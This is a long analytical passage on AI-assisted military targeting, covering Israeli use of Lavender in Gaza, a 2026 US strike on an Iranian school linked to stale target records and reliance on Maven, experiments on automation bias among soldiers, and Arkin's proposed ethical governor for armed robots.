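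B. defended the use of scores by saying he trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This is a serious argument, since grieving soldiers may well see enemies where there are none, but grieving people also chose the thresholds and casualty limits. Another officer thought the casualty policy had an element of revenge. B. also said the machine "did it coldly" and this made it easier, so the software may have reduced the soldiers' reluctance as well as their anger.

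Ben Daniel combines the two explanations, arguing that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing and that AI supplied the means. He cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly replied that he did not care about targets and told Halevi to bring down buildings. Suchman likewise points to the looser rules that accompanied the Gospel.

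Ben Daniel goes too far in claiming that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI. If Netanyahu gave the order as reported, it did not depend on a list of names, and air forces flattened cities long before they had computers. Ben Daniel's other claim, that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions, is more plausible. A military that requires an approved target for every strike can bomb more places if software keeps supplying targets. In that case, the software let commanders pursue the policy without openly abandoning their own procedures.

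### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An investigator would need a record of each strike that included the target's score, the threshold that day, the time spent on review, the casualty limit and the people who died. The investigator could then compare days when the limit was five with days when it was 15. If deaths per strike rose and fell with the limit while the software stayed the same, commanders' choices would explain much of the death toll.

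The investigator could measure the software's effect by comparing the suspects Lavender marked to those human analysts found under the same orders. If reviewers spent less time on Lavender's names and rejected fewer of them, even when the evidence was no better, that would be a sign that the score itself weakened their judgement. Commanders who did not know where a name came from would be a useful control group, since they could not defer to the software without knowing it was involved.

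The military could also test reviewers in training by adding the names of known civilians to a list of suspects and giving each reviewer either 20 seconds or an hour per name. If those with an hour caught most of the planted names and those with 20 seconds caught few, the main problem would be the time limit, which commanders set. If reviewers with an hour still approved most of the civilians as targets, deference to the score would be a likelier explanation.

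## The strike on the Minab school in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. No American targeting error this century has killed more children. Hurried commanders and targeting software both played a part in the strike. The Pentagon has investigated it but has not published its findings.

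Amnesty International put the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* instead gives the state media figure of 168 as the total killed. An Iranian-American journalist objected in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that nobody outside the regime had confirmed any number. Human Rights Watch (2026), however, matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets, which supports part of the count.

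There is less doubt about who fired. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the neighboring naval base that day, and Just Security notes that the fragments are also consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate them. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, and said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

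### An old record and a note nobody passed on

The school building was once part of the base used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2026 the US targeting database still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. That description may well have been correct when someone first entered it. It became false because the building's use changed, which is the kind of change Wynne has in mind when he writes about indeterminacy.

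At least one person, an intelligence analyst, noticed the changes and in 2019 wrote remarks about them in a digital tool, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg for the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The tool was not connected to the official database, and the remarks never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years without correcting the entry.

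The analyst had questioned a category that everyone else took for granted, which is what reflexivity requires. The question made no difference because the organisation had no reliable way for one person's doubt to lead to a change in the record.

The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that Congress's auditors criticised the system in 2020, and that some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

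The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images behind the strike were seven years old. If so, they were taken in about 2019, when the playground was already there. Newer images would then have helped only if someone had looked at them and asked what the building was for.

### The last checks before the attack

People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times (2026) that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The school was entered in Maven under its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

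In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed alerts that some records needed checking again, and that senior commanders had set them aside (summarised in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Three unnamed people described this to CNN. Two of them said the reason was "expediency", according to CNN's follow-up report on KEYT, a Californian television station. Analysts had been updating the records of mobile and more threatening targets first. That order makes sense because a missile launcher can move overnight, but a building's occupants can also change.

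An alert about the age of a record is easy to dismiss when many records carry one. If 600 of 1,000 targets had such an alert, a commander would know that the data was old, but not which of the 600 buildings had become a school. If a proper check took two hours per building, 50 analysts working 12-hour shifts could check all 600 in two days. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that checking would have taken days, not months.

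Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a delay might have lost them the element of surprise. They could still have left unchecked buildings off the first day's target list. The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire on an aircraft he thought was attacking him, whereas the United States chose the day of this attack, and the school had had its own fence for about ten years.

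Two other reviews might have caught the error. One is vetting by intelligence agencies, which *JP 3-60* makes optional. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Centcom asked for it.

The other is a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, but officials said none of them looked at the Minab site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon by roughly 90 percent, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept. Top commanders had opposed the cuts when Hegseth polled them that year, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. The review was missing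 both because of the staff cuts and because commanders had decided to keep the specialists out of planning.

Such a review was not mandatory and might not have saved the school. It probably had a better chance than most of the other steps, because the specialists begin by mapping the civilians in an area. A lawyer who trusted the record would have seen a naval facility and approved it as a target. The collateral damage method takes the target's identity as given, so it would not have exposed the error either.

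### What the investigations have established

Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March and promised to share the truth "when we have it". A general from outside Centcom led it and submitted the results in April. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, unnamed sources told Bloomberg in October that Pentagon officials meant to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections. As of early December, there is no sign that it has been released.

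A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. Officials had said for several months that the report was nearly complete, but the Pentagon said publicly in October that the investigation was still going on. The bill's wording would let the Pentagon delay disclosure by not declaring the work finished.

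Anyone can check the satellite images of the fence and the playground. The analyst's note, the dismissed alerts, the reliance on Maven and the missing review are known only from anonymous officials and other anonymous sources. Their accounts broadly agree, but several newspapers may have relied on some of the same people, and people inside an investigation can choose which office's failures to mention.

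The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of outside experts, conducted the other main inquiry. In September it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and at a sports complex in Lamerd, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. They found no evidence of military use of the school. The US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The findings are not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

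The experts also judged that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes them as writing that the United States acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". That judgement depends on what particular people knew. Commanders who read an alert and dismissed it knew there was some risk, though perhaps not how much, while staff who thought software had already checked the record may not have known of any.

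The mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the officials in the leaked accounts describe a building that stayed on an old list. Both could be right if Centcom had recent intelligence about the commander but old information about the buildings. In that case, the recent intelligence gave its staff a reason to check the site again.

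### The check that staff expected from Maven

Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Nobody has explained why. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, so they may have assumed that a wrong entry in one would visibly conflict with data in another.

A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was to blame. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract's terms.

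The officials and Palantir can both be right. Software malfunctions when it fails to do what its developers built it to do. If nobody had built Maven to check the age of a record, it worked correctly when it presented an old one, but the staff were still relying on a check that did not exist. Each party could also place responsibility elsewhere. The agency that supplied the data could expect Centcom to verify it, Centcom's staff could expect Maven to do so, and Palantir could refer to its contract.

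Palantir's reply does not make clear whether the company knew what its users believed. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, and some of them keep the software running at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa. They were well placed to hear about a misunderstanding, but whether they did is not public. After the strike, Palantir added a function that reviews the underlying intelligence again and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. Its addition suggests that the earlier version had no such check, but does not suggest that the contract had required one.

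CNN's report complicates this explanation, because if the Pentagon's platform already displayed alerts about old records, it is odd that anyone was waiting for Maven to raise them. Perhaps the alerts appeared in the database, where some commanders saw and dismissed them, but not on the screens of people who worked on the targets later. Those people would have assumed that an entry without a warning had been verified. The Pentagon's report could clarify this, which would help determine who was reckless and who was misled.

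A check that people wrongly trust can do more damage than one they know is missing. In this invented example, a targeting staff starts with 100 wrong records, and each check works independently.

| Situation | Share of wrong records each real check catches | Wrong records that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Three real checks | 80% | About 1 |
| Two real checks, and staff know there is no third | 80% | 4 |
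| Two real checks, and staff believe software does a third | 50% | 25 |

Losing the third check lets three more errors through. The false belief lets through another 21, because it makes the people doing the two remaining checks less careful. Nobody has measured how much less careful the Centcom staff were, if at all, so the 50 percent is only an illustration. Even a diligent analyst with a few minutes for each target will sensibly spend them on whatever she thinks the software doesn't cover, and if she is mistaken, she will check the wrong things.

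This resembles the errors of omission that automation bias produces, except that Maven may have had no such alarm. Staff who expected a warning would have been reassured when none came, whereas the Vincennes and Patriot crews had treated an aircraft's failure to respond as a sign of a threat.

A contractor and a command could prevent this particular mistake with fairly little effort. The screen could show the date a person last verified each target, and the training could list what the software does not check. They could also put a few records with known errors into an exercise and see whether anyone objected.

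### Whether it could have happened without AI

Many people blamed AI in the first weeks after the strike, but former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that humans had overlooked clear signs of a school, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also found that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

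Later evidence supports their account of how the error began. People classified the building, wrote the note in the wrong place and failed to update the entry, and much of this happened before Maven was central to US targeting. The military has also made this kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building, the military's databases did not show the embassy at that location, and several reviews missed the mistake.

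It is harder to say whether people would have caught the error before the attack if they had not used AI. A Palantir executive estimated that planning a thousand targets took about six months in 2003. Six months of human work does not guarantee that a database is updated, as Belgrade shows, but it gives more people a chance to look at a photograph and question why it shows a football pitch. If the first day's target list had been shorter, planners might also have left the building for later or dropped it.

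The speed was a political choice, as it was in Gaza, and software made that choice easier to carry out. An administration that wanted 1,000 strikes in a day could have ordered them without Maven, but its staff would have needed to start much earlier or attack fewer places. AI therefore seems to have contributed by shortening the time available to catch the error and by leading some people to believe, wrongly, that something else would catch it. Several officials' accounts of how planning worked support the first claim, but the second rests on a single reported finding. The public cannot tell how many people held that belief or whether any of them handled the Minab record.

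Software might also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that a program could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The school operated openly, so this check would have had a good chance of finding it. But commanders might have dismissed the alert, since CNN reported that they were already dismissing the ones they had.

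### Elish's moral crumple zone

When many people and a complicated system contribute to a disaster, the public may blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who had little real control but takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts emphasised the pilots' errors more than the years of automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

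The idea would fit Minab only if someone close to the strike had little control over it and took most of the blame. The sailors who launched the missiles were closest and had almost no means of checking the target, but nobody seems to be blaming them. The 2019 analyst is a more likely candidate. Headlines about a "missed remark" could suggest that the analyst should have tried harder, although the analyst is the only person known to have recorded the changes.

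Elish's description best fits the Centcom staff who, according to the officials, relied too much on Maven. These staff did not set the pace of the campaign, cut the civilian-harm teams or decide what Maven would check, although the word "overreliance" suggests that the fault was theirs. The description will fit closely if the Pentagon's report ends with reprimands for them and for no one above them. There is some precedent for this, since the CIA dismissed one mid-level officer and reprimanded six other employees after the Belgrade bombing.

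So far, however, nobody has publicly taken the blame. The UN mission held the United States responsible as a state, and the president has said that the truth may never come out. The crumple zone concept also doesn't cover the senior commanders who reportedly dismissed the alerts, or Hegseth, who cut the teams, because they had considerable control.

People can also shift blame onto a machine. If the public concludes that "AI bombed a school", the officers who set aside the warnings are held less accountable, so Semafor's sources were right to resist that account. Their own phrase, "human error", also obscures responsibility when they don't specify whose error it was. An analyst who misses a change in a photograph and a commander who ignores an alert have both made human errors, but only the commander had the authority to take the building off the list.

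## Experiments on people who decide with machine advice

Experimenters write the machine's advice and know which of it is wrong, so they can measure how often people trust it too much or too little. They have mostly tested cadets and civilians on simple tasks, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, people gave in to worthless advice from a robot. In others, they ignored correct labels or trusted a machine less than a human.

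### Identifying aircraft

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants had a guide to the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They saw each aircraft, partly obscured, for seven or ten seconds. After answering, most received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn made the recommendation right or wrong at random, and described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing.

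People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards algorithm aversion. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the best informed.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers only the easier trials, because in the harder ones a feature was completely hidden and nobody could check the advice.

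| | West Point cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same, adjusted, as a share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The adjusted figures are about twice as high because they leave out the trials in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. About half the advice was wrong, so the cadets made their 20 errors in the roughly 258 trials with wrong advice, or 8 percent. Kahn and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it, but this made little difference.

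The young civilians had a good reason to take advice, since people who know they are guessing may sensibly defer to an adviser. In the practice rounds they identified 52 percent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77 percent. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this difference in skill, and the cadets still did better after it.

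The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted a trial as algorithm aversion whenever the AI was right and the participant did not change their answer. The number of trials suggests that they included people whose first answer already matched the advice, and who so had nothing to reject. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in the practice rounds, they would have disagreed with correct advice in only about 59 trials and kept their wrong answer in about 30 of those, or half. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 80 percent. These estimates are rough, since the practice rounds had no time limit, but they show that the two groups could differ widely even though their figures in the table are nearly identical. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's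 own first answer. It therefore only weakly supports their conclusion that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, though they say they cannot prove it. About 14 percent of the cadets answered both quiz questions on AI correctly, compared with 0.28 percent of the original 9,000 adults. But in the comparison with young civilians, people who knew more about AI were not measurably better at resisting wrong advice, so lessons about AI are a doubtful explanation. The groups also differed in other ways. West Point selects its students, all the cadets attended an American academy, and they took the test three years after the public did. More than half of the 529 invited cadets did not complete it.

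The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and it mattered little whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The young civilians hardly distinguished between a tested adviser and an untested one. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the description did not predict accuracy, because the researchers had set the advice at random for both tested and untested advisers. Relying more on tested systems would help the cadets in an army that tests its software thoroughly and reports the results honestly, but it would mislead them if developers had tested a system only in a very different war.

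### A target on the screen and a target in memory

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues reports a 2024 experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers or walked past them. The trainees could watch the stranger while they decided whether to fire a remote weapon, which they controlled with a computer mouse. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent. In some clips, boxes and labels imitated object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

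Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right choice. In the first set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. Dobos and colleagues report coefficients of a statistical model, which imply that in the clearer footage trainees chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when the stranger had a camera, meaning they shot most of the people carrying cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes. In the second set, where the stranger held a gun or a phone, trainees were right about 95 percent of the time in clear footage, so the labels could hardly have improved their choices.

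Dobos and colleagues warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore all of them. People also tend to trust what they see for themselves over information from an unfamiliar tool. The study had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, a longer account of the work, describes some of the ethical concern about such software as premature, but only for fairly simple situations in which soldiers feel confident about what they see. For those situations, the results offer some reassurance that soldiers will not follow a wrong label against the evidence of their own eyes, but they also suggest that a correct label may not stop a soldier from shooting a photographer.

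Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced, and colleagues ran two experiments, which the university described in *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*. Participants, who were not soldiers, controlled a simulated armed drone. They briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or allies, then had to remember how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. The researchers had told participants that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong, yet about two-thirds changed their minds when it disagreed. Their first choices were right about 70 percent of the time and their final choices only about 50 percent.

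The advice was worthless, so these people trusted it too much, but their mistake was understandable. Anyone who has seen a picture for less than a second has reason to doubt their memory, and a second opinion usually helps.

### Approving strikes on a machine's recommendation

According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026) and used it in two experiments. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who had to decide whether to approve strikes. The study is much larger than the other experiments on military personnel.

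*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest for strikes that would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, which Shereshevsky thinks legal scholars too often take for granted, though he warns against relying heavily on a single study.

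Comparing how much people trust a machine with how much they trust a human does not show whether they trust either the right amount. If half of all proposed strikes deserve approval, and officers approve 80 percent of those proposed by human analysts and 70 percent of those proposed by software, they trust the software less but trust both too much. Trusting the software less would be a mistake only if it were at least as reliable as the analysts.

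The effect of the extra detail is also unclear. The team concludes that explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, but explanations can also make a poor recommendation more persuasive. Researchers could distinguish these effects by attaching equally detailed explanations to good and bad recommendations and checking whether participants rejected more of the bad ones.

The officers who described approving Lavender's targets in 20 seconds were following orders, whereas someone in an experiment can refuse a strike without consequences, so their accounts don't necessarily contradict this result. If Israeli personnel are wary of machine recommendations when left to themselves, command policy is a likelier explanation for the quick approvals in Gaza than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than is warranted,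 the resulting errors stem from senior officers' decisions, not the operator's bias.

Senior American officers also say their trust in AI is conditional. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports a survey experiment from October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a fictional war and rated how far they trusted it. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's precision, how much control people kept, and how many civilians died. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest number of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. The highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 and international regulation raised it by 0.09, while full autonomy lowered it by 0.09. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

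The survey measured what officers say about trust, and they may behave differently. It also gave them the number of civilian deaths as a fact, whereas in a war they would have an estimate at best. The survey therefore shows that officers care about harm they know of, but it doesn't show whether they would notice an unreliable casualty estimate.

### Moral advice and the feeling of responsibility

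Researchers can mark an answer as wrong when the question is whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, but less easily when it is whether soldiers or civilians should die. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied advice on the second kind of question. For three months, 62 American cadets worked with an assistant in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21.

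The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose who would die. Their five options ranged from sacrificing six million soldiers to save all the civilians to sacrificing four million civilians to save all the soldiers, and the three in between divided the deaths. After each cadet chose, the assistant gave written advice to minimise total deaths. This led 20 of the 41 cadets whose assistant was a robot, and ten of the 21 whose assistant was a human, to change their answer. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. By the end, about a third of all the cadets protected civilians more than they had at first, and only one protected them less.

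The robot was therefore about as influential as the human, although several cadets said they distrusted it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Cadets said they were simply following the assistant in no more than 8 percent of the explanations at either stage. Most explanations contained moral reasons, which changed along with the advice. About a third of cadets mentioned protecting civilians after the first recommendation, and 57 percent did after the second.

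This could be moral deliberation, since people who deliberate should change their minds when they hear a good argument. But the cadets may also have given extra weight to whatever they had just read. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because every cadet received the same advice in the same order and no group answered three times without advice. Some cadets may also have assumed that the researchers kept asking because they expected a different answer. Reversing the order of the advice for half the cadets would help, as would presenting both arguments together, which Tossell and colleagues recommend for real advisory systems.

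In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Adriana Salatino of Belgium's Royal Military Academy and colleagues had cadets play drone operators and decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets made these decisions without AI, with an "aggressive" AI and with a "conservative" one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in morally difficult situations. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

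The people who decide how aggressive the software is may therefore influence choices that the operator later has to answer for. The lower ratings of responsibility also support Cummings's prediction that operators would attribute some responsibility to software. The cadets may have been right to do so, because the AI did affect their choices. It would be more worrying if they took less care as a result, but ratings of responsibility don't measure that.

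Salatino and colleagues also measured the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own action has caused something. Psychologists often measure it indirectly by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its result, which tends to seem shorter when people feel they caused the result. On an indirect measure, the cadets' sense of agency was stronger in morally difficult situations. A cadet could therefore feel closely involved in an attack and still report less responsibility for it.

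Military life may weaken the sense of agency even without a machine. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020), civilians seemed to feel less agency when someone ordered them to act than when they chose freely. Junior cadets gave long estimates of the time between their action and its result in both cases, which suggests that even their free choices felt less like their own. To isolate the effect of AI advice, researchers would need to compare it with human orders as well as with unaided choices.

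### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what participants could check for themselves.

| Experiment | Participants | What they could check | Effect of the machine's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed encounters | 81 Australian trainee officers | The person on the screen | No significant effect |
| Aircraft identification | 236 US cadets | A partly hidden aircraft, using a guide | Changed to a wrong answer in about 8% of trials with wrong advice |
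| Drone simulation | Civilians | Only their memory of a picture | About two-thirds changed their minds when the robot disagreed |
| Strike approval | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | The information in front of them | Approved strikes less readily than on human intelligence |
| War dilemma | 62 US cadets | Their own moral views | About half changed their answer, as with a human adviser |

Across the first three experiments, the advice had more influence when participants had less evidence of their own. This pattern is plausible, but the experiments also differed in many other ways, and nobody has varied the evidence while keeping the people and the task the same.

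If the pattern holds, the Australian result applies better to a soldier looking through a gunsight than to an analyst reading a score. The analyst cannot check a score based on phone records by looking at the man being scored. To disagree with it, she would need to see the records and have time to read them.

The Australian trainees and the Californian civilians had all learned that the machine could be wrong, yet the trainees disregarded its advice and the civilians gave in to it, so warnings alone do not explain much about how people respond. A general warning encourages caution but does not identify which advice to doubt. A more specific one, such as "this model often mistakes farm tools for rifles in poor light", might help people reject the bad advice and keep the good.

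The effects of military training are difficult to separate from those of the tasks. Soldiers and civilians took the same test only in the West Point comparison, and those two groups differed in more than their training.

Higher stakes made people distrust machines in one experiment but not in another. The Israeli participants were more wary of the software when more civilians were at risk, but the Californian participants deferred to a robot even though their task was also about killing. People who fear making a terrible mistake may look for whichever source seems more reliable. They may trust themselves when they can examine the evidence and turn to the machine when they have only a vague memory of it.

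Distrust of software can save lives when the software proposes a strike, but it can lead to civilian deaths when the software warns that civilians are present. The Israeli experiment concerned approval for strikes, so it cannot show whether the same people would have ignored a warning. Armies need to test reactions to proposed targets and to warnings separately, because an officer who is sceptical of proposed targets may be just as sceptical of warnings.

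### What the experiments leave out

In several experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing any advice. This lets researchers measure how far the advice changes people's minds, but it may also make participants more independent, because they have already committed to an answer. An officer who opens Maven sees the software's label first and may never form a separate opinion. The West Point experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants were never in a position to miss an enemy that the AI had failed to flag. Yet officials' accounts of the Minab strike describe something closer to an error of omission.

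Most of the tests were also short. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In their own experiment, half the advice was wrong. A targeting officer might use a system that is right 97 times out of 100, see no mistakes for weeks, and gradually stop looking for them. The cadets' low error rate could therefore understate how often they would err after a year in a targeting cell. Tossell and colleagues gave cadets three months with their assistant, but then tested them on a single dilemma.

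Participants in these tests also could not question a language model about its recommendation and receive a fluent defence of it. US forces already use a language model in Maven. The effect of these exchanges on people's decisions is an urgent subject for research, given the Israeli finding that more detail removes people's wariness, especially if a model can produce equally convincing reasons for a good target and a bad one.

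Experiments on single decisions also provide little evidence about the total amount of force used. Shereshevsky regards an increase in that total as the more serious danger, although his argument is theoretical. The law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require an army to attack every lawful target, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike them all. Software that supplies 50 targets a day removes that limit. Officers could scrutinise each target, reject all the unlawful ones, and still cause far more destruction than before.

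None of the experiments measured reflexivity. The West Point cadets had a guide to enemy aircraft that was correct by definition, and the Australian trainees had rules that determined the right answer. Participants could not do better by asking whether the guide was out of date, as the analyst in 2019 did with the Minab record, or whether the rules defined hostile intent too broadly.

Researchers could give analysts a model's list of suspects and a short description of how developers chose its training examples. The description would reveal a serious flaw, such as counting rescue workers as fighters. The researchers could record how many analysts read the description, how many noticed the flaw, and how many asked someone to correct the list. They could also vary the time limit and the rank of the person who presented the list, because a lieutenant might see the problem and say nothing to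 a colonel.

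## The ethical governor: a proposal to put the laws of war into the weapon

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed equipping armed robots with software that would check each attack against the law of war and block any that broke it. He developed the idea in the late 2000s with funding from the US Army. His proposal is specific enough for critics to examine step by step.

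### How the governor checks an attack

Arkin called the software an "ethical governor", after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running at a safe speed. The software sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the motors and weapons that carry them out.

Before a mission, people have to authorise lethal force, and somebody has to accept responsibility for it. The governor also needs two kinds of rule. Prohibitions come from the law of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, or from the orders for the mission, such as a ban on firing outside a marked zone. Obligations come from the orders, for example "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The robot may then fire only if all of these conditions hold:

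- its certainty about what the target is reaches a threshold that staff set before the mission
- no prohibition applies
- at least one obligation applies
- the expected civilian harm is within the limit for a target of that military importance

Programmers write each rule as a logical statement. In the prototype, the ban on attacking cultural property became a rule that the robot may not fire if it has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark. The robot holds fire by default and attacks only when the attack is lawful and an order requires it.

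For the last condition, staff rate the target's military necessity from one to five. Arkin's team invented these limits to demonstrate the idea:

| Military necessity of the target | Most civilian harm allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and looks for the release point that would harm the fewest civilians. If every release point breaks a prohibition or exceeds the limit, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot holds its fire and reports which rule stopped it.

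Operators can override the governor by switching off individual rules or, if two people give permission, by changing the stored laws of war. The governor therefore restrains the robot more firmly than it restrains the army that owns the robot.

The governor was one part of a larger design. An abstract quoted in FoAM's *robot ethics* lists three others: behaviour that follows ethical limits from the start, functions modelled on emotions that would adjust the robot's conduct after it had done wrong, and a mechanism for advising operators of their responsibility. Georgia Tech's *Ethical Guide for Robot Warriors in the Works* (2009) described the governor as in the first stages of development. Arkin's team demonstrated it in a simulator.

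### An invented convoy

Suppose an armed drone finds three trucks parked at the edge of a village, inside the zone where it may attack. Its software classifies them as military with 94 percent confidence, above the threshold of 90. A clinic stands to the west of the trucks, and a family is at home in a farmhouse to the east. An order to engage enemy convoys is active, and staff have rated such convoys at level two.

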